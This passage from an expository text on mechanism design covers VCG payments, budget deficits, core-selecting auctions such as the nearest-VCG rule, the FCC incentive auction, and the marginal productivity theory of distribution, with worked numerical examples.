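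VCG therefore balances the budget if and only if each person has just one possible Lindahl price for the chosen outcome. If the paper cost 5 to write, the only possible prices would be 3 for Paul and 2 for William. All three would gain nothing, and there would be no deficit. The result depends only on the prices people actually pay, so it doesn't matter if several prices for a rejected outcome would all lead people to avoid it.

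Ordinary market prices may not match VCG charges because everyone has to pay the same price for the same object. Suppose Paul values a copy of another work at 8 and William values one at 6, and producing one copy costs 10 while producing two costs 11. Each reader's marginal contribution is 3, so VCG charges Paul 5 and William 3. A single price would have to be at least 5.5 for the producer to make both copies and at most 6 for William to buy one. At any price in that range, both readers pay more than their VCG charges. If every value and cost were 2 lower, the price would have to be at least 4.5 and at most 4, so no single price would work. Lindahl prices exist in both cases because they can differ between readers.

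### Who should own what

Making honesty best only on average, given what each participant expects of the others, is less demanding than making it a dominant strategy. Segal and Whinston show in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* that, in a large class of settings, this weaker requirement does not remove the need for a subsidy.

They define the *marginal core* as the set of divisions of v(N) that pay nobody more than M_i. It has at least one member if the M_i add up to at least v(N), and more than one if they add up to more. Suppose that participants' private values are independent and smoothly connected. Segal and Whinston prove that efficient bargaining without a subsidy is impossible if:

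- the marginal core is never empty, and there is some chance that it contains more than one division
- each participant might turn out to have values that make their participation unnecessary, so that the best outcome is the same whether or not they take part

(If participants who stay out can still harm others, for example by polluting, these values must also be the ones that leave the others worst off.)

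The reasoning resembles the argument that fixed the licence price at 5. A participant who might be unnecessary must still be willing to take part. Starting from that case, the need for honest reports determines how quickly a participant's average pay must rise as their values change, and it rises to at least their average M_i. But the M_i always add up to at least v(N), and sometimes to more, so on average v(N) is not enough to cover the payments.

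This covers a buyer and a seller who are unsure whether they can trade profitably, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed in 1983. It also covers a public good like Erik's paper, even if the producer can exclude anyone who doesn't pay. Delacrétaz and colleagues show that in their model the marginal core has more than one member exactly when the chosen outcome has several possible Lindahl prices, so we can check either condition to tell whether VCG runs a deficit.

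Changing who owns what can reduce the subsidy. Suppose two people each value an object at somewhere between 0 and 24, with every value equally likely and each person's value independent of the other's. If one of them owns it outright, its average value without trade is 12. Always giving it to the person who values it more would raise the average to 16. Segal and Whinston show that the required subsidy equals the average gain from bargaining, which is 4 here.

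If the person who does not own the object has the right to take it for a fixed price of 12, they will do so whenever it is worth more than 12 to them. This alone raises its average value to 15. Bargaining can add only 1 more, so the average subsidy falls from 4 to 1. Courts use similar *liability rules* when they let someone cause harm in return for paying damages. Segal and Whinston find that with two people, the fixed price that minimizes the subsidy is the owner's average value for the object.

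The impossibility result does not cover every form of shared ownership. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with sufficiently equal shares can bargain efficiently without a subsidy. A partner with a middling value might end up either buying or selling, so it may be that staying out would change the best outcome whatever their value.

### Paying for actions instead of reports

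The same incentive works when participants choose actions instead of reporting values. Let W be the total value created by everyone's actions. Each participant i receives the amount by which W would fall if i did nothing and the others' actions stayed the same. Participant i cannot affect what the others would create without i, so if i alone changes their action and W rises by 3, i's pay also rises by 3.

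A function that tracks every participant's gains in this way is a *potential function*. At a best outcome, no change of action can raise W, so nobody can gain by changing their action alone, and the outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*. If there are finitely many possible actions and participants take turns making changes that increase their own pay, W rises each time, so they eventually reach an equilibrium.

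They may reach a bad one, however. Suppose two guards protect buildings, and the total is the value of all guarded buildings. The first guard can watch building A or building B, each worth 10. The second can watch A or an empty shed worth nothing. The best arrangement puts the first guard at B and the second at A, for a total of 20. But if the first guard is at A and the second is at the shed, the total is 10 and neither can improve it alone. If the first guard moved to B, A would be left unguarded, and if the second moved to A, it would already have a guard.

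This equilibrium creates half of the best total, and Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that no equilibrium creates less under the following conditions. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, build on his result. For totals that never fall when someone does more, the conditions are:

- an action adds at most as much to a larger set of actions as to a smaller one
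- each participant's pay is at least their marginal contribution
- the payments add up to no more than the total

If the first condition holds, paying everyone exactly their marginal contribution also meets the last two, because diminishing contributions add up to at most the total.

The proof compares an equilibrium with a best outcome. If participant i switched to their action from the best outcome, their pay would be at least what that action adds to what the others are doing. Since i has no reason to switch, i's current pay is already at least this much. If everyone kept their current actions and also took their actions from the best outcome, the total would rise by at most the sum of what those actions would add separately, because contributions diminish. That sum is at most the participants' combined current pay, which is at most the current total. But the rise would be at least the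 best total minus the current one, so the current total is at least half of the best.

The guarantee improves when the participants' actions overlap less. Liu and colleagues discuss a version that uses the *curvature* c, the largest fraction of its standalone value that an action can lose when added to all the others. An equilibrium then achieves at least 1/(1 + c) of the best total. If no action can lose more than a fifth of its value, the guarantee is about 83%. For the guards, c is 1, because a guard at A adds nothing if the other is already there.

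Engineers face the same choice of payments when they design systems of agents that make their own decisions. *Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) studies how to assign payoffs to these agents so that the resulting game has good properties. The payoffs need not be real money, so they don't have to add up to the total. One alternative to marginal contributions is the Shapley value, which here divides the value of each building equally among the guards who watch it. The Shapley value also meets Vetta's conditions, because with diminishing contributions nobody's Shapley value is below their marginal contribution.

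With Shapley payments, the bad arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. The second guard would leave the shed for A and collect 5, and the first guard would then move to B to earn 10 instead of 5. But sharing can also attract too many people to the same place. Suppose both guards can watch either A, worth 10, or B, now worth only 4. A guard at B would rather earn 5 by joining the other at A, although this adds nothing to the total. The two rules compare as follows:

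| | Best total | Equilibrium totals with marginal contributions | Equilibrium totals with Shapley payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B worth 10 each, second guard limited to A or the shed | 20 | 20 and 10 | 20 |
| A worth 10, B worth 4, both guards free to choose | 14 | 14 | 10 |

More guards can make the crowding worse. Suppose ten guards can each watch either a building worth 10 or any of nine others worth 0.99 each. Shapley payments lead all ten to the valuable building, because each earns 1 there and would earn only 0.99 elsewhere. They protect a total value of 10, although they could have protected 18.91. With marginal contribution payments, at least one equilibrium always achieves the best total, so they are the better choice if the designer can start the agents near a good arrangement. If the designer has no control over where the agents start, neither rule is better in every case.

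Vetta's guarantee does not apply when a participant's marginal contribution grows as others join. If a project creates 10 when two people both work on it and nothing otherwise, each person's marginal contribution is 10 when both work, so each is paid 10. But neither gains by starting alone, so both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, and it creates no value.

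## When participants or goods are complements

In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a government is selling two radio licences. A national bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for just one, and each of two local bidders would pay $2 billion for a single licence. The VCG mechanism gives each local bidder a licence and charges them nothing.

The licences create $4 billion of value. If either local bidder left, the best total would be $2 billion, so each has a marginal contribution of $2 billion. Paying both in full would use up the $4 billion and leave nothing for the seller or the national bidder. Those two could make $2 billion together, so the outcome is unstable. The local bidders are not substitutes, because losing both would lower the total by only $2 billion, less than the $4 billion sum of their marginal contributions.

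The problem is not a lack of competition. If the government had sold the two licences as one, all three bidders would have been willing to pay $2 billion for it, and the bidding would have pushed the price up to about that. (It would also have wasted 2, since only one local bidder could have won.)

### How bidders can exploit the charges

The seller can lose money when another bidder joins. If the national bidder faces only one local bidder, the winner pays 2. Suppose a second local bidder joins and values a licence at x, between 0 and 2. The two local bidders now win. The newcomer pays nothing, because the others get a total value of 2 with or without it. The first local bidder pays 2 − x, which is the 2 that the national bidder would have had without the first local bidder, minus the newcomer's x. Each dollar the newcomer adds to its bid therefore reduces the seller's revenue by a dollar,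 so the seller would do best to keep the newcomer out.

Because each local bidder's bid lowers the other's charge, they can profit by colluding even when they would both lose if everyone bid honestly. Suppose each values a licence at 0.5. With honest bids, the national bidder wins and pays 1. But if both local bidders bid 2, they each win a licence for nothing. Neither could profit by doing this alone, since a local bidder that bid 2 while the other bid 0.5 would pay 1.5. The glove owners each had a reason to break their pact, but the local bidders don't, because as long as one of them bids 2, the other wins for nothing with any positive bid.

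One company can get the same result by posing as two. Suppose a company replaces the local bidders and values one licence at 0.5 and the pair at 1. Under its own name, it would have to pay 2 to win the pair. If it registers under two names and bids 2 for one licence under each name, it gets both for nothing.

The charges also discourage mergers that create value. Suppose the original local bidders, which each value one licence at 2, could merge and make the two licences worth 4 + X together. Separately, they pay nothing and gain 4 in total. The merged company would pay 2, because it would take both licences from the national bidder, and would gain 2 + X. The bidders therefore merge only if X is more than 2, although any positive X would raise the total value.

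### Why substitutes prevent this

Suppose instead that the national bidder values each licence at 1, whether or not it gets the other. The licences are then substitutes for every bidder. A local bidder that takes one deprives the national bidder of 1 and pays 1, so the seller collects 2 and the outcome is stable. Revenue also no longer falls as the second local bidder's value rises:

| Second local bidder's value | Revenue if the national bidder wants only the pair | Revenue if the national bidder values each licence at 1 |
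|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the original example, each local bidder pays only for the harm that its own participation adds. Once one local bidder has taken a licence, the national bidder has no use for the remaining licence, so the other local bidder does no further harm by taking it. Together the local bidders cost the national bidder 2, but neither pays for that loss.

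When goods are substitutes, an extra good is worth less to the other bidders the more goods they already have. Ausubel and Milgrom use this to prove that losing bidders cannot gain by colluding. A colluder pays at least what its goods would add to the value of the goods the honest bidders actually won. This is at least what those goods would add if the honest bidders had everything else, which is the price a losing bidder would pay to take them alone. A losing bidder who valued the goods above that price would have won them by bidding honestly. Bidding under several names fails for a similar reason, because the separate charges add up to at least what one name would pay for the whole package.

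Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that VCG can discourage valuable mergers even when goods are substitutes, but their example includes a national bidder that wants the goods only as a pair. If bidders are substitutes, the definition implies that a merged group earns at least what its members earned separately plus whatever the merger adds to total value.

If anything, VCG may then encourage too many mergers. Suppose the local bidders' only rival wants one licence and values it at 1. If they bid separately, they each pay 1, because each keeps the rival from winning. If they merged, they would pay 1 in total, so they might merge even if merging destroyed almost 1 of value.

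*Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (Hartline, 2026) shows that VCG revenue can fall when a buyer's value rises, even when goods are substitutes. Suppose two buyers want one item each, and both value item A at 2 and item B at 0. The winner of A pays 2. If one of them comes to value B at 2, they take different items and both pay nothing. The outcome is still stable because no other buyer has offered to pay more.

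### One bidder that wants a package

A single bidder for which goods are not substitutes can make the VCG outcome unstable. Ausubel and Milgrom prove this for auctions with at least four possible bidders, any of which might have *additive* values, meaning that a package is worth the sum of its goods. If the seller cannot rule out such a bidder, there are additive values for the others that make the outcome unstable.

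Their proof constructs such values, and three bidders are enough for a simple example. Bidder 1 values goods A and B at 2 as a pair and at nothing separately, while bidder 2 values them at 1 each. They tie, and the seller earns 2. If bidder 3 joins and values only A, at 1.5, then bidder 3 gets A and bidder 2 gets B, for a total of 2.5. Without either one, the total would be 2, so each gains 0.5 and the seller's revenue falls to 1.5. The seller and bidder 1 could make 2 together, more than the 1.5 they now receive.

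Bidder 2 can also profit from bidder 1's demand for a package when bidder 3 is absent. If bidder 2 enters a second bid of 2 for A under a false name, it wins both goods for a total of 1, half their value to bidder 2.

Some sets of bids still give a stable outcome when goods are complements for one or more bidders. But the seller has to choose the rules before seeing the bids, and bidders are most likely to want packages when the goods are complements.

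### Zero revenue in practice

The zero charges in DeKalb and Kenosha, described earlier, had the same cause. In the main stage of the US incentive auction of 2016–17, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular won three blocks of spectrum each and Dish Network won one. The assignment stage then determined which of the seven blocks, labelled A to G, each company got, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) guaranteed adjacent blocks to any company with more than one.

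Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, give the bids, shown here in millions of dollars:

| Arrangement | T-Mobile | U.S. Cellular | Dish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dish A, T-Mobile BCD, U.S. Cellular EFG | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0 | 12.2 |
| T-Mobile ABC, Dish D, U.S. Cellular EFG | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0 | 9.1 |
| T-Mobile ABC, U.S. Cellular DEF, Dish G | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.237 | 4.637 |
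| U.S. Cellular ABC, T-Mobile DEF, Dish G | 0.01 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.247 |

The other two possible arrangements attracted no positive bids. The FCC chose the first one.

Dish wanted block G, but could have it only if both of the other companies moved. If T-Mobile had bid nothing, U.S. Cellular's bid for EFG would still have kept Dish out of G. If U.S. Cellular had bid nothing, T-Mobile's bid for BCD would still have kept Dish out, because EFG would have been the only three adjacent blocks left for U.S. Cellular. As in the licence example, the two companies together caused the loss, but neither did so alone, so VCG charged neither of them.

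The FCC held 228 of these assignment auctions. Ausubel and colleagues treat the bids as the companies' true values and find that the charges were too low to be stable in 38 of the auctions, or one in six. Three of the 38 raised no revenue at all. Stable charges would have raised the total from $135.9 million to $140.3 million, or about 3%, with the same bids. But companies might have bid differently if they had expected different charges.

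The failure was common but involved little money. Companies considered the blocks nearly interchangeable, and the assignment stage produced only about 0.7% of the auction's revenue. Ausubel and colleagues, who helped design and run the auction, suggest that the FCC may have had a good reason to keep these charges low. Only main-stage revenue counted towards the target for completing the auction, and companies that expected to get their preferred blocks cheaply could bid more in the main stage. Ausubel and colleagues recommend a rule that guarantees stable charges for regulators that do not mind which stage the money comes from.

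### Buying electricity or a route

When the auctioneer is buying, VCG can pay suppliers too much. Suppose a grid operator needs 800 megawatts for an hour. Two small plants can each supply half of this at a cost of $2,000. A large plant can supply all of it for $10,000 but cannot run at half power. If either small plant were unavailable, the operator would have to use the large one. VCG therefore pays each small plant $10,000 − $2,000 = $8,000, for a total of $16,000, and the operator would rather buy from the large plant at any price between $10,000 and $16,000.

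If the large plant could supply half the power for 5, it could replace just one of the small plants. VCG would then pay each small plant 5, and the total of 10 would be stable. Ausubel and Milgrom note that when identical units are sold, the substitutes condition only requires each extra unit to be worth no more to a bidder than the one before. When identical units are bought, each extra unit must cost a supplier at least as much as the one before. Start-up costs and minimum output levels violate this condition because they make the first units the most expensive.

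Buying a route can cause the same problem. Suppose one carrier covers the leg from A to B and another covers the leg from B to C, at a cost of 2 each, while a third offers a direct journey from A to C for 10. VCG again pays 8 for each leg. If there is no direct carrier but each leg has a rival carrier with a cost of 5, VCG pays 5 for each leg, and the payments are stable.

As with buyers, the payments are stable exactly when the carriers are substitutes. The carriers in the first case are not substitutes, because the direct journey adds 6 to the cost whether it replaces one leg or both.

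### Raising the charges until they are stable

A core-selecting rule chooses the same winners as VCG for any given bids but raises their charges until the outcome is stable for the reported values. The rule considers every group C of bidders. The winners outside C must together pay at least the loss they cause to C:

the sum of their charges ≥ the most C could have had without them − what C gets in the outcome.

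No winner pays more than they bid. If C contains everyone except one winner, the right-hand side equals that winner's VCG charge. In the licence example, the only other requirement is that the local bidders together pay the 2 that the national bidder would have gained.

Many pairs of charges meet this requirement, including (0, 2) and (2, 0). Robert Day and Peter Cramton proposed finding the charges that raise the lowest total revenue the constraints allow, then choosing from these the ones closest to the VCG charges, as measured by the sum of squared differences. VCG charges both local bidders nothing, so each pays 1 under this *nearest-VCG rule*. Bünz, Lubin and Seuken write in *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2022) that auctioneers use it more often than any other core-selecting rule.

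This rule removes the earlier opportunities for manipulation. The local bidders must pay at least 2 in total to win both licences, however they are organised. If they value a licence at 0.5 each, they would lose money by bidding 2, whether they are two companies or one company with two names. Merging leaves their combined charge at 2, so they have no reason to avoid a merger that creates value.

Twenty bidders can form more than a million groups, so the auctioneer starts with only a few of the constraints. It calculates charges from these, then looks for the group that could offer the seller the most without making any member worse off. If that offer beats the current revenue, the auctioneer adds the group's constraint and recalculates.

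An example in Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, has three goods and three winners, each of whom bid 20 for one good. Rival bidders offer 10 for any single good, 28 for A and B, 26 for A and C, 23 for B and C, and 41 for all three. If the auctioneer starts with the VCG charges, the search goes as follows:

| Charges for A, B and C | Revenue | Best alternative offer |
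|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 41 from the bidder for all three |
| 13.67, 13.67, 13.67 | 41 | 41.67 from the bidder for A and B, with the winner of C |
| 14, 14, 13 | 41 | nothing above 41 |

The auctioneer needed only two additional constraints. The bids for the packages AC and BC required none, because the winners of those goods already paid more than these bidders offered.

### The loss of honesty

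Under the nearest-VCG rule, unlike under VCG, a winner can lower its own charge by bidding less for what it wins. If one local bidder in the licence example cuts its bid from 2 to 1, both still win, but its charge falls from 1 to 0.5 and the other's rises to 1.5. It could pay almost nothing by bidding close to zero, but if both local bidders try this, the national bidder wins.

If the other bids stay the same, the most a winner can save by lying is its charge minus its VCG charge. It can save this much by bidding only its VCG charge for the package it wins, since it never pays more than it bids. Added up over the winners, these possible savings equal the revenue minus the VCG revenue, so choosing the lowest stable revenue keeps their total as small as stability allows. Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, show that rules that choose this revenue give the strongest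 incentives for honest reports among core-selecting rules.

Requiring honesty only in equilibrium, instead of as a dominant strategy, does not solve the problem. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, assume that bidders know their own values and the odds of everyone else's, and choose the bids that are best on average. They prove that an auction can then produce stable outcomes for the bidders' true values, whatever those are, only if everyone receives their VCG payoff. If the VCG outcome is unstable for some values, no auction can do this.

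The proof resembles the earlier argument about efficient bargaining without a subsidy. A stable outcome never gives bidder i more than M_i. If bidders' values are independent, the possible values meet some technical conditions, and a bidder with no use for anything gains nothing, then every efficient auction must give i the same average payoff as VCG, which is the average of M_i. A payoff that never exceeds M_i but has the same average must equal M_i with probability 1.

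Goeree and Lien also work out how bidders would respond to the nearest-VCG rule. Each local bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the national bidder's anywhere between 0 and 2. The national bidder bids its true value, but each local bidder bids about 0.17 less than its value, or zero if its value is below 0.17. A local bidder that raised its bid would be more likely to win. But if the two local bidders would have won anyway and the national bid is higher than its own, its payment rises by half of the increase and the other local bidder's payment falls by the same amount.

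Each local bidder therefore bids less than its true value and relies on the other's bid to help beat the national bidder. If they value a licence at 0.6 each and the national bidder values the pair at 1, they should win, but they bid about 0.43 each and lose. On average in this setting, the auction creates 98% of the value that VCG does and raises 91% of the revenue. Its outcomes are guaranteed to be in the core for the reported values, but they are on average 26% further than VCG's from the core for the true values.

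Bünz and colleagues report that Lawrence Ausubel and Oleg Baranov analysed the equilibria of three core-selecting rules and found that efficiency and revenue improve as the local bidders' values become more correlated, while VCG does worse. For a given combined value, VCG collects least when the local bidders' values are equal. If the national bidder offers 0.6, two local bidders with values of 1 and 0.2 pay 0.4 in total, but two who both have values of 0.6 pay nothing.

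Day and Milgrom's defence of core-selecting rules relies on reported values. According to Bünz and colleagues, Day and Milgrom argue that an auctioneer wants to be sure that no group of bidders offered more in total than the winners are paying. Core-selecting rules also limit the gains from using false names and give the seller no reason to exclude qualified bidders. *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* adds that, with a lowest-revenue rule, higher bids never reduce the seller's revenue.

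This is a good answer to a losing bidder who complains that the winners paid too little, because the bidder can base that complaint only on the bids. It is less helpful to a government that mainly wants revenue, because if the local bidders understate their values, the charges can satisfy every constraint and still raise less than VCG would.

Bidders may also depart from their equilibrium strategies. Bünz and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Marszalec in which participants did so, yet three core-selecting rules produced more efficient outcomes than VCG. Attempts to collude may explain VCG's poor results.

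The nearest-VCG rule may not be the best lowest-revenue rule either. Bünz and colleagues computed equilibria for 366 such rules in 29 versions of the auction with one national and two local bidders. The versions differed in the bidders' likely values and how closely those values were correlated. On average, 20 rules beat the nearest-VCG rule on efficiency, incentives and revenue, and seven of them did so in every version. The best rules gave better incentives to bidders with large values.

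### Using what the seller already knows

The impossibility theorem assumes that a bidder might have no use for any of the goods. A seller who can rule this out may be able to get both honest bidding and a stable outcome. The weakest-type mechanism described earlier can use this knowledge to charge more than VCG while keeping honest bidding a dominant strategy.

Suppose the seller in the licence example knows that each local bidder values a licence at 1 or more. If one of them valued it at exactly 1, the best total would be 3. The other bidders get 2 from the actual outcome, so that bidder's charge is 3 − 2 = 1. Both local bidders therefore pay 1, which is enough for stability. The nearest-VCG rule sets the same charges, but here neither bidder can lower its charge by bidding less.

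Prasad and colleagues prove that an honest core-selecting rule exists if and only if the weakest-type charges are stable. If they are, there may be infinitely many such rules, because some charges can sometimes be reduced without making the outcome unstable. In the licence example, the charges would be unstable if we knew only that the local bidders' values are at least 0.5, because they would pay 0.5 each, less in total than the national bidder's offer of 2.

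When the weakest-type charges are too low, Prasad and colleagues raise them by the smallest total amount that makes the outcome stable. In their example with three goods, if the seller knows that the winner of B values it at 17 or more and the winner of C values it at 15 or more, the weakest-type charges for A, B and C are 10, 17 and 15. The winners of A and B would together pay 27, less than the 28 another bidder offers for the pair, so the charge for A rises to 11.

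Only the winner of A can now gain by lying, and it can save at most 1, compared with 4 under the nearest-VCG rule. The seller also earns 43 instead of 41. But the method depends on the seller's information being correct. If the winner of B values B at only 16, a charge of 17 would make a bidder that should win drop out.

### When bidders both buy and sell

In some auctions, participants can also sell what they own, such as spectrum, fishing rights or water rights. Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, show that in such auctions substitutes no longer guarantee stability. VCG can be unstable even with only one good.

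In one example, an auctioneer offers one unit of a divisible good to three bidders. After buying q units, bidders 1 and 2 each value a little more at 4 − q per unit, while bidder 3 values it at 2 − q. Bidder 3 should sell one unit so that bidders 1 and 2 can each buy one. All three then value a little more at 3 per unit, so no further trade would help.

The total value is 4.5, and removing any one bidder lowers it to 3.75. Each bidder therefore gains 0.75, and the auctioneer gets 2.25. This gives the auctioneer and bidder 1 a total of 3, but they could make 3.5 by trading the auctioneer's unit between themselves. The auctioneer buys bidder 3's unit for 3.25 and can resell it for only 2.75, and the loss of 0.5 comes out of the revenue from the auctioneer's own unit.

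As in matching markets, buyers and sellers are complements, so VCG has to subsidize their trade even though there is only one good.

Complementary goods, however, need not make the outcome unstable. In another of Rostek and Yoder's examples, an auctioneer offers one unit each of two goods to three bidders. At the start, all three have the same marginal value for either good. The goods are complements for bidder 1 and substitutes for the other two. But each bidder's value for buying equal amounts of both goods does not depend on how much of one good they have swapped for the other.

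Bidder 1 should therefore get 3/7 of each good, and bidders 2 and 3 should each get 2/7 of each good. The auction effectively sells one product, the pair, which every bidder wants, and each bidder values each additional amount less as they get more. VCG is stable here even though the goods are complements.

Rostek and Yoder generalize this to auctions that meet two conditions. The bidders must start with an efficient allocation, so they cannot gain by trading among themselves before the auction. They must also agree on a set of packages whose values do not depend on one another. For spectrum, these could be a licence covering both Los Angeles and Chicago and the right to swap spectrum in one city for spectrum in the other. For electricity, they could be a contract to supply both cities equally and a contract to transmit power between them.

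Both conditions matter. If bidders start with different marginal values for a good, there is always some quantity the auctioneer could offer that makes VCG unstable for some group of participants. Even if the initial allocation is efficient, bidders may substitute between goods so differently that buying more of one good leads them to trade another among themselves, and the auctioneer then has to subsidize that trade.

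VCG is therefore more promising for selling new supply to similar bidders than for moving goods away from owners who have little use for them, a major aim of the incentive auction. An auctioneer could instead charge everyone the same price per unit, which never subsidizes trade between bidders. But bidders would then understate how much they want to trade, and the allocation would usually be inefficient. For a class of auctions in which bidders substitute between goods in the same way, Rostek and Yoder show that VCG raises more revenue on average than a uniform price if the bidders' starting values are similar enough. VCG is also most likely to be stable when those values are similar.

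## Large economies and perfect competition

Half a century before von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced coalitional games, economists were arguing about whether wages, rents and interest would exactly use up an economy's output if each equalled what a little more labour, land or capital would add. In a large economy they often do, even where the same rule would pay a small group much more than it produces. There are exceptions among large economies, though, and the payments also add up exactly in some very small ones.

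### Do wages and rents use up the output?

*The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, a history of this debate, traces it to David Ricardo's account of rent. Farmers hire labour until the last worker adds no more than the going wage, and landowners keep the rest of the harvest. One could also hire land until the last acre adds no more than its rent, and leave the rest to the workers. The classical economists saw no reason why the two calculations should agree. John Bates Clark asserted in 1889 that they do, and Philip Wicksteed proved it in 1894 for production with *constant returns to scale*, where multiplying every input by some number multiplies output by the same number.

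Suppose L units of labour and K units of capital produce f(L, K). Write f_L for the marginal product of labour, which is the rate at which output rises as labour increases and capital stays fixed, and f_K for the marginal product of capital. With constant returns,

f(tL, tK) = t f(L, K) for every positive number t.

Let t rise slightly from 1. Labour then grows at the rate L and capital at the rate K, so the left side grows at the rate L f_L + K f_K. The right side grows at the rate f(L, K). The two rates must be equal:

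L f_L + K f_K = f(L, K).

The left side is the total paid to labour and capital, so these payments use up the output exactly. A. W. Flux pointed out that this is a case of *Euler's theorem*. More generally, if multiplying all inputs by t multiplies output by t to the power d, the payments add up to d times the output. For example, if output is L × K, then d is 2. Ten units of labour and ten of capital produce 100, and each unit has a marginal product of 10, so paying all 20 units would take 200.

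Wicksteed at first believed that constant returns were universal. Mathematicians call production functions with constant returns homogeneous, and Edgeworth mocked the claim with the line "rational conduct is a homogeneous function, adds the modern savant". Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto objected that monopolies and indivisible equipment are common in industry, and Wicksteed later withdrew the claim.

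Léon Walras and Knut Wicksell found a better defence, in which competition brings about constant returns. If a firm has decreasing returns, something is left over after labour and capital receive their marginal products. Whoever runs the firm keeps the remainder, so workers and capitalists set up their own firms, bidding up wages and interest until nothing is left over. With increasing returns, the payments would exceed the output, so everyone would rather be an employee, and wages and interest would fall. The adjustment stops only when each firm has reached the size with the lowest average cost, where returns are constant for small changes in size. This defence fails in industries where average cost keeps falling as a firm grows, because no firm ever reaches such a size.

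### The last unit and the whole person

John Hobson and Albert Aftalion objected that the payments do not add up if a factor's product is defined as the loss its withdrawal would cause. Friedrich von Wieser had already given an example in 1889. Three units of a factor produce 10 together, and each could produce 3 elsewhere. If one unit leaves, the other two produce 6 elsewhere, so output falls by 4. Paying each unit 4 would take 12, but only 10 is available. This is the deficit that results from paying everyone M_i in a convex game.

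Marshall, Edgeworth and Clark replied that Hobson's units were too large, because a marginal product is the effect of an infinitesimal change. The reply is sound if producers can adjust smoothly to having slightly less of a factor, but making each unit a small part of the economy doesn't ensure that they can. If there are 300 units and the best enterprise still needs exactly three, they form 100 trios and produce 1,000. When one unit leaves, the remaining 299 form 99 trios and a pair, which produce 990 + 6 = 996. Output still falls by 4, and paying every unit that amount would take 1,200. If units could divide their time among several trios, the remaining 299 could work entirely in trios and produce 996⅔. Output would then fall by 3⅓, and 300 payments of that amount would add up to exactly 1,000.

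A worker may also supply many units of labour. In an example from *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, successive units of labour on a field add 10, 8 and 6 to the harvest. If three people supply one unit each, losing any one of them would reduce the harvest by 6, so a wage of 6 pays each their marginal contribution. But if one person supplies all three units at that wage, they earn 18, while their marginal contribution is the whole harvest of 24.

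Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, distinguish the marginal contribution of the last unit of a commodity from that of the whole person. A price equal to the marginal product of the last unit is enough to guide resources to their best use. People paid at that price receive their whole marginal contribution only if their supply is too small to change the price. For example, someone who could raise the wage from 6 to 8 by supplying two units instead of three has some monopoly power, even if they never use it.

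### Two growing populations

Two simple economies show when growth closes the gap. In the first, each worker supplies one unit of labour and each owner supplies one machine. A group with a workers and b owners produces the square root of a × b, which has constant returns. If there are r workers and r owners, they produce r. Without one of them, the others would produce the square root of r(r − 1), so everyone's marginal contribution is

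M_i = r − √(r(r − 1)).

As r grows, this approaches 1/2, the marginal product in Euler's theorem:

| Workers and owners, each | Output | M_i | Sum of the M_i | Excess | Stable wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.513 | 10.26 | 0.26 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.501 | 100.25 | 0.25 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

M_i is about 1/2 + 1/(8r) and there are 2r people to pay, so the excess approaches 1/4 rather than zero. As a share of output, however, the excess falls from 100% to 2.6% and then to 0.25%.

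The range of stable wages shrinks too. Any worker and any owner can produce 1 together, and the population divides into r such pairs with only r to share, so every pair must receive exactly 1. All workers therefore earn the same wage, and each owner gets 1 minus that wage. Neither amount can be more than M_i, so the wage must lie in the narrow range shown in the last column.

In the second economy, r people each own a left glove and r people each own a right glove. A pair sells for 1, so the total is again r. As in the small market with two gloves of each kind, everyone's marginal contribution is 1, so the rule's payments add up to 2r however large r is. With a million gloves of each kind, the payments exceed the total by a million, and any price for a left glove between 0 and 1 is still stable.

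The important condition is that adding one participant raises the total by about as much as removing one lowers it. With 100 workers and 100 owners, losing a worker lowers output by 0.501, and gaining one raises it by 0.499. With equal numbers of left and right gloves, losing a left glove lowers the total by 1, but gaining one adds nothing. A graph of the total against the number of left gloves therefore has a kink where the numbers are equal, and the kink is just as sharp in a population of millions.

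One extra left glove removes the gap, as it did in the small glove game. Each left-glove owner then has a marginal contribution of 0 and each of the r right-glove owners has a marginal contribution of 1, so the contributions add up to r at any scale.

If people can choose which kind of glove to make before they trade, those on the crowded side expect to earn nothing and have a reason to switch. Their choices push the numbers towards equality, where the gap is largest, so exactly equal numbers should not be dismissed as an unlikely coincidence.

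### When competition is perfect

Makowski and Ostroy call a market perfectly competitive if everyone takes prices as given and nobody could change the market-clearing prices by demanding or supplying a different amount. Textbooks often require only the first condition. Two people trading with each other can meet it by agreeing to treat some price as fixed, but either could still change that price by asking for a different trade.

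*The No-Surplus Condition as a Characterization of Perfectly Competitive Equilibrium* (Ostroy, 1980) describes perfect competition in terms of marginal contributions. A participant who receives their marginal contribution M_i leaves the others with what they could have made on their own, so the others gain no surplus from trading with that participant. Competition is perfect when this is true of everyone. The others can then replace any participant without loss, so nobody has any bargaining power.

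Makowski's *A characterization of perfectly competitive economies with production* (1980) developed the idea in parallel for economies with firms. Ostroy's *A Reformulation of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution* (1984) returned to the subject Clark and Wicksteed had debated. Makowski and Ostroy call the condition *full appropriation* because each participant keeps everything they add.

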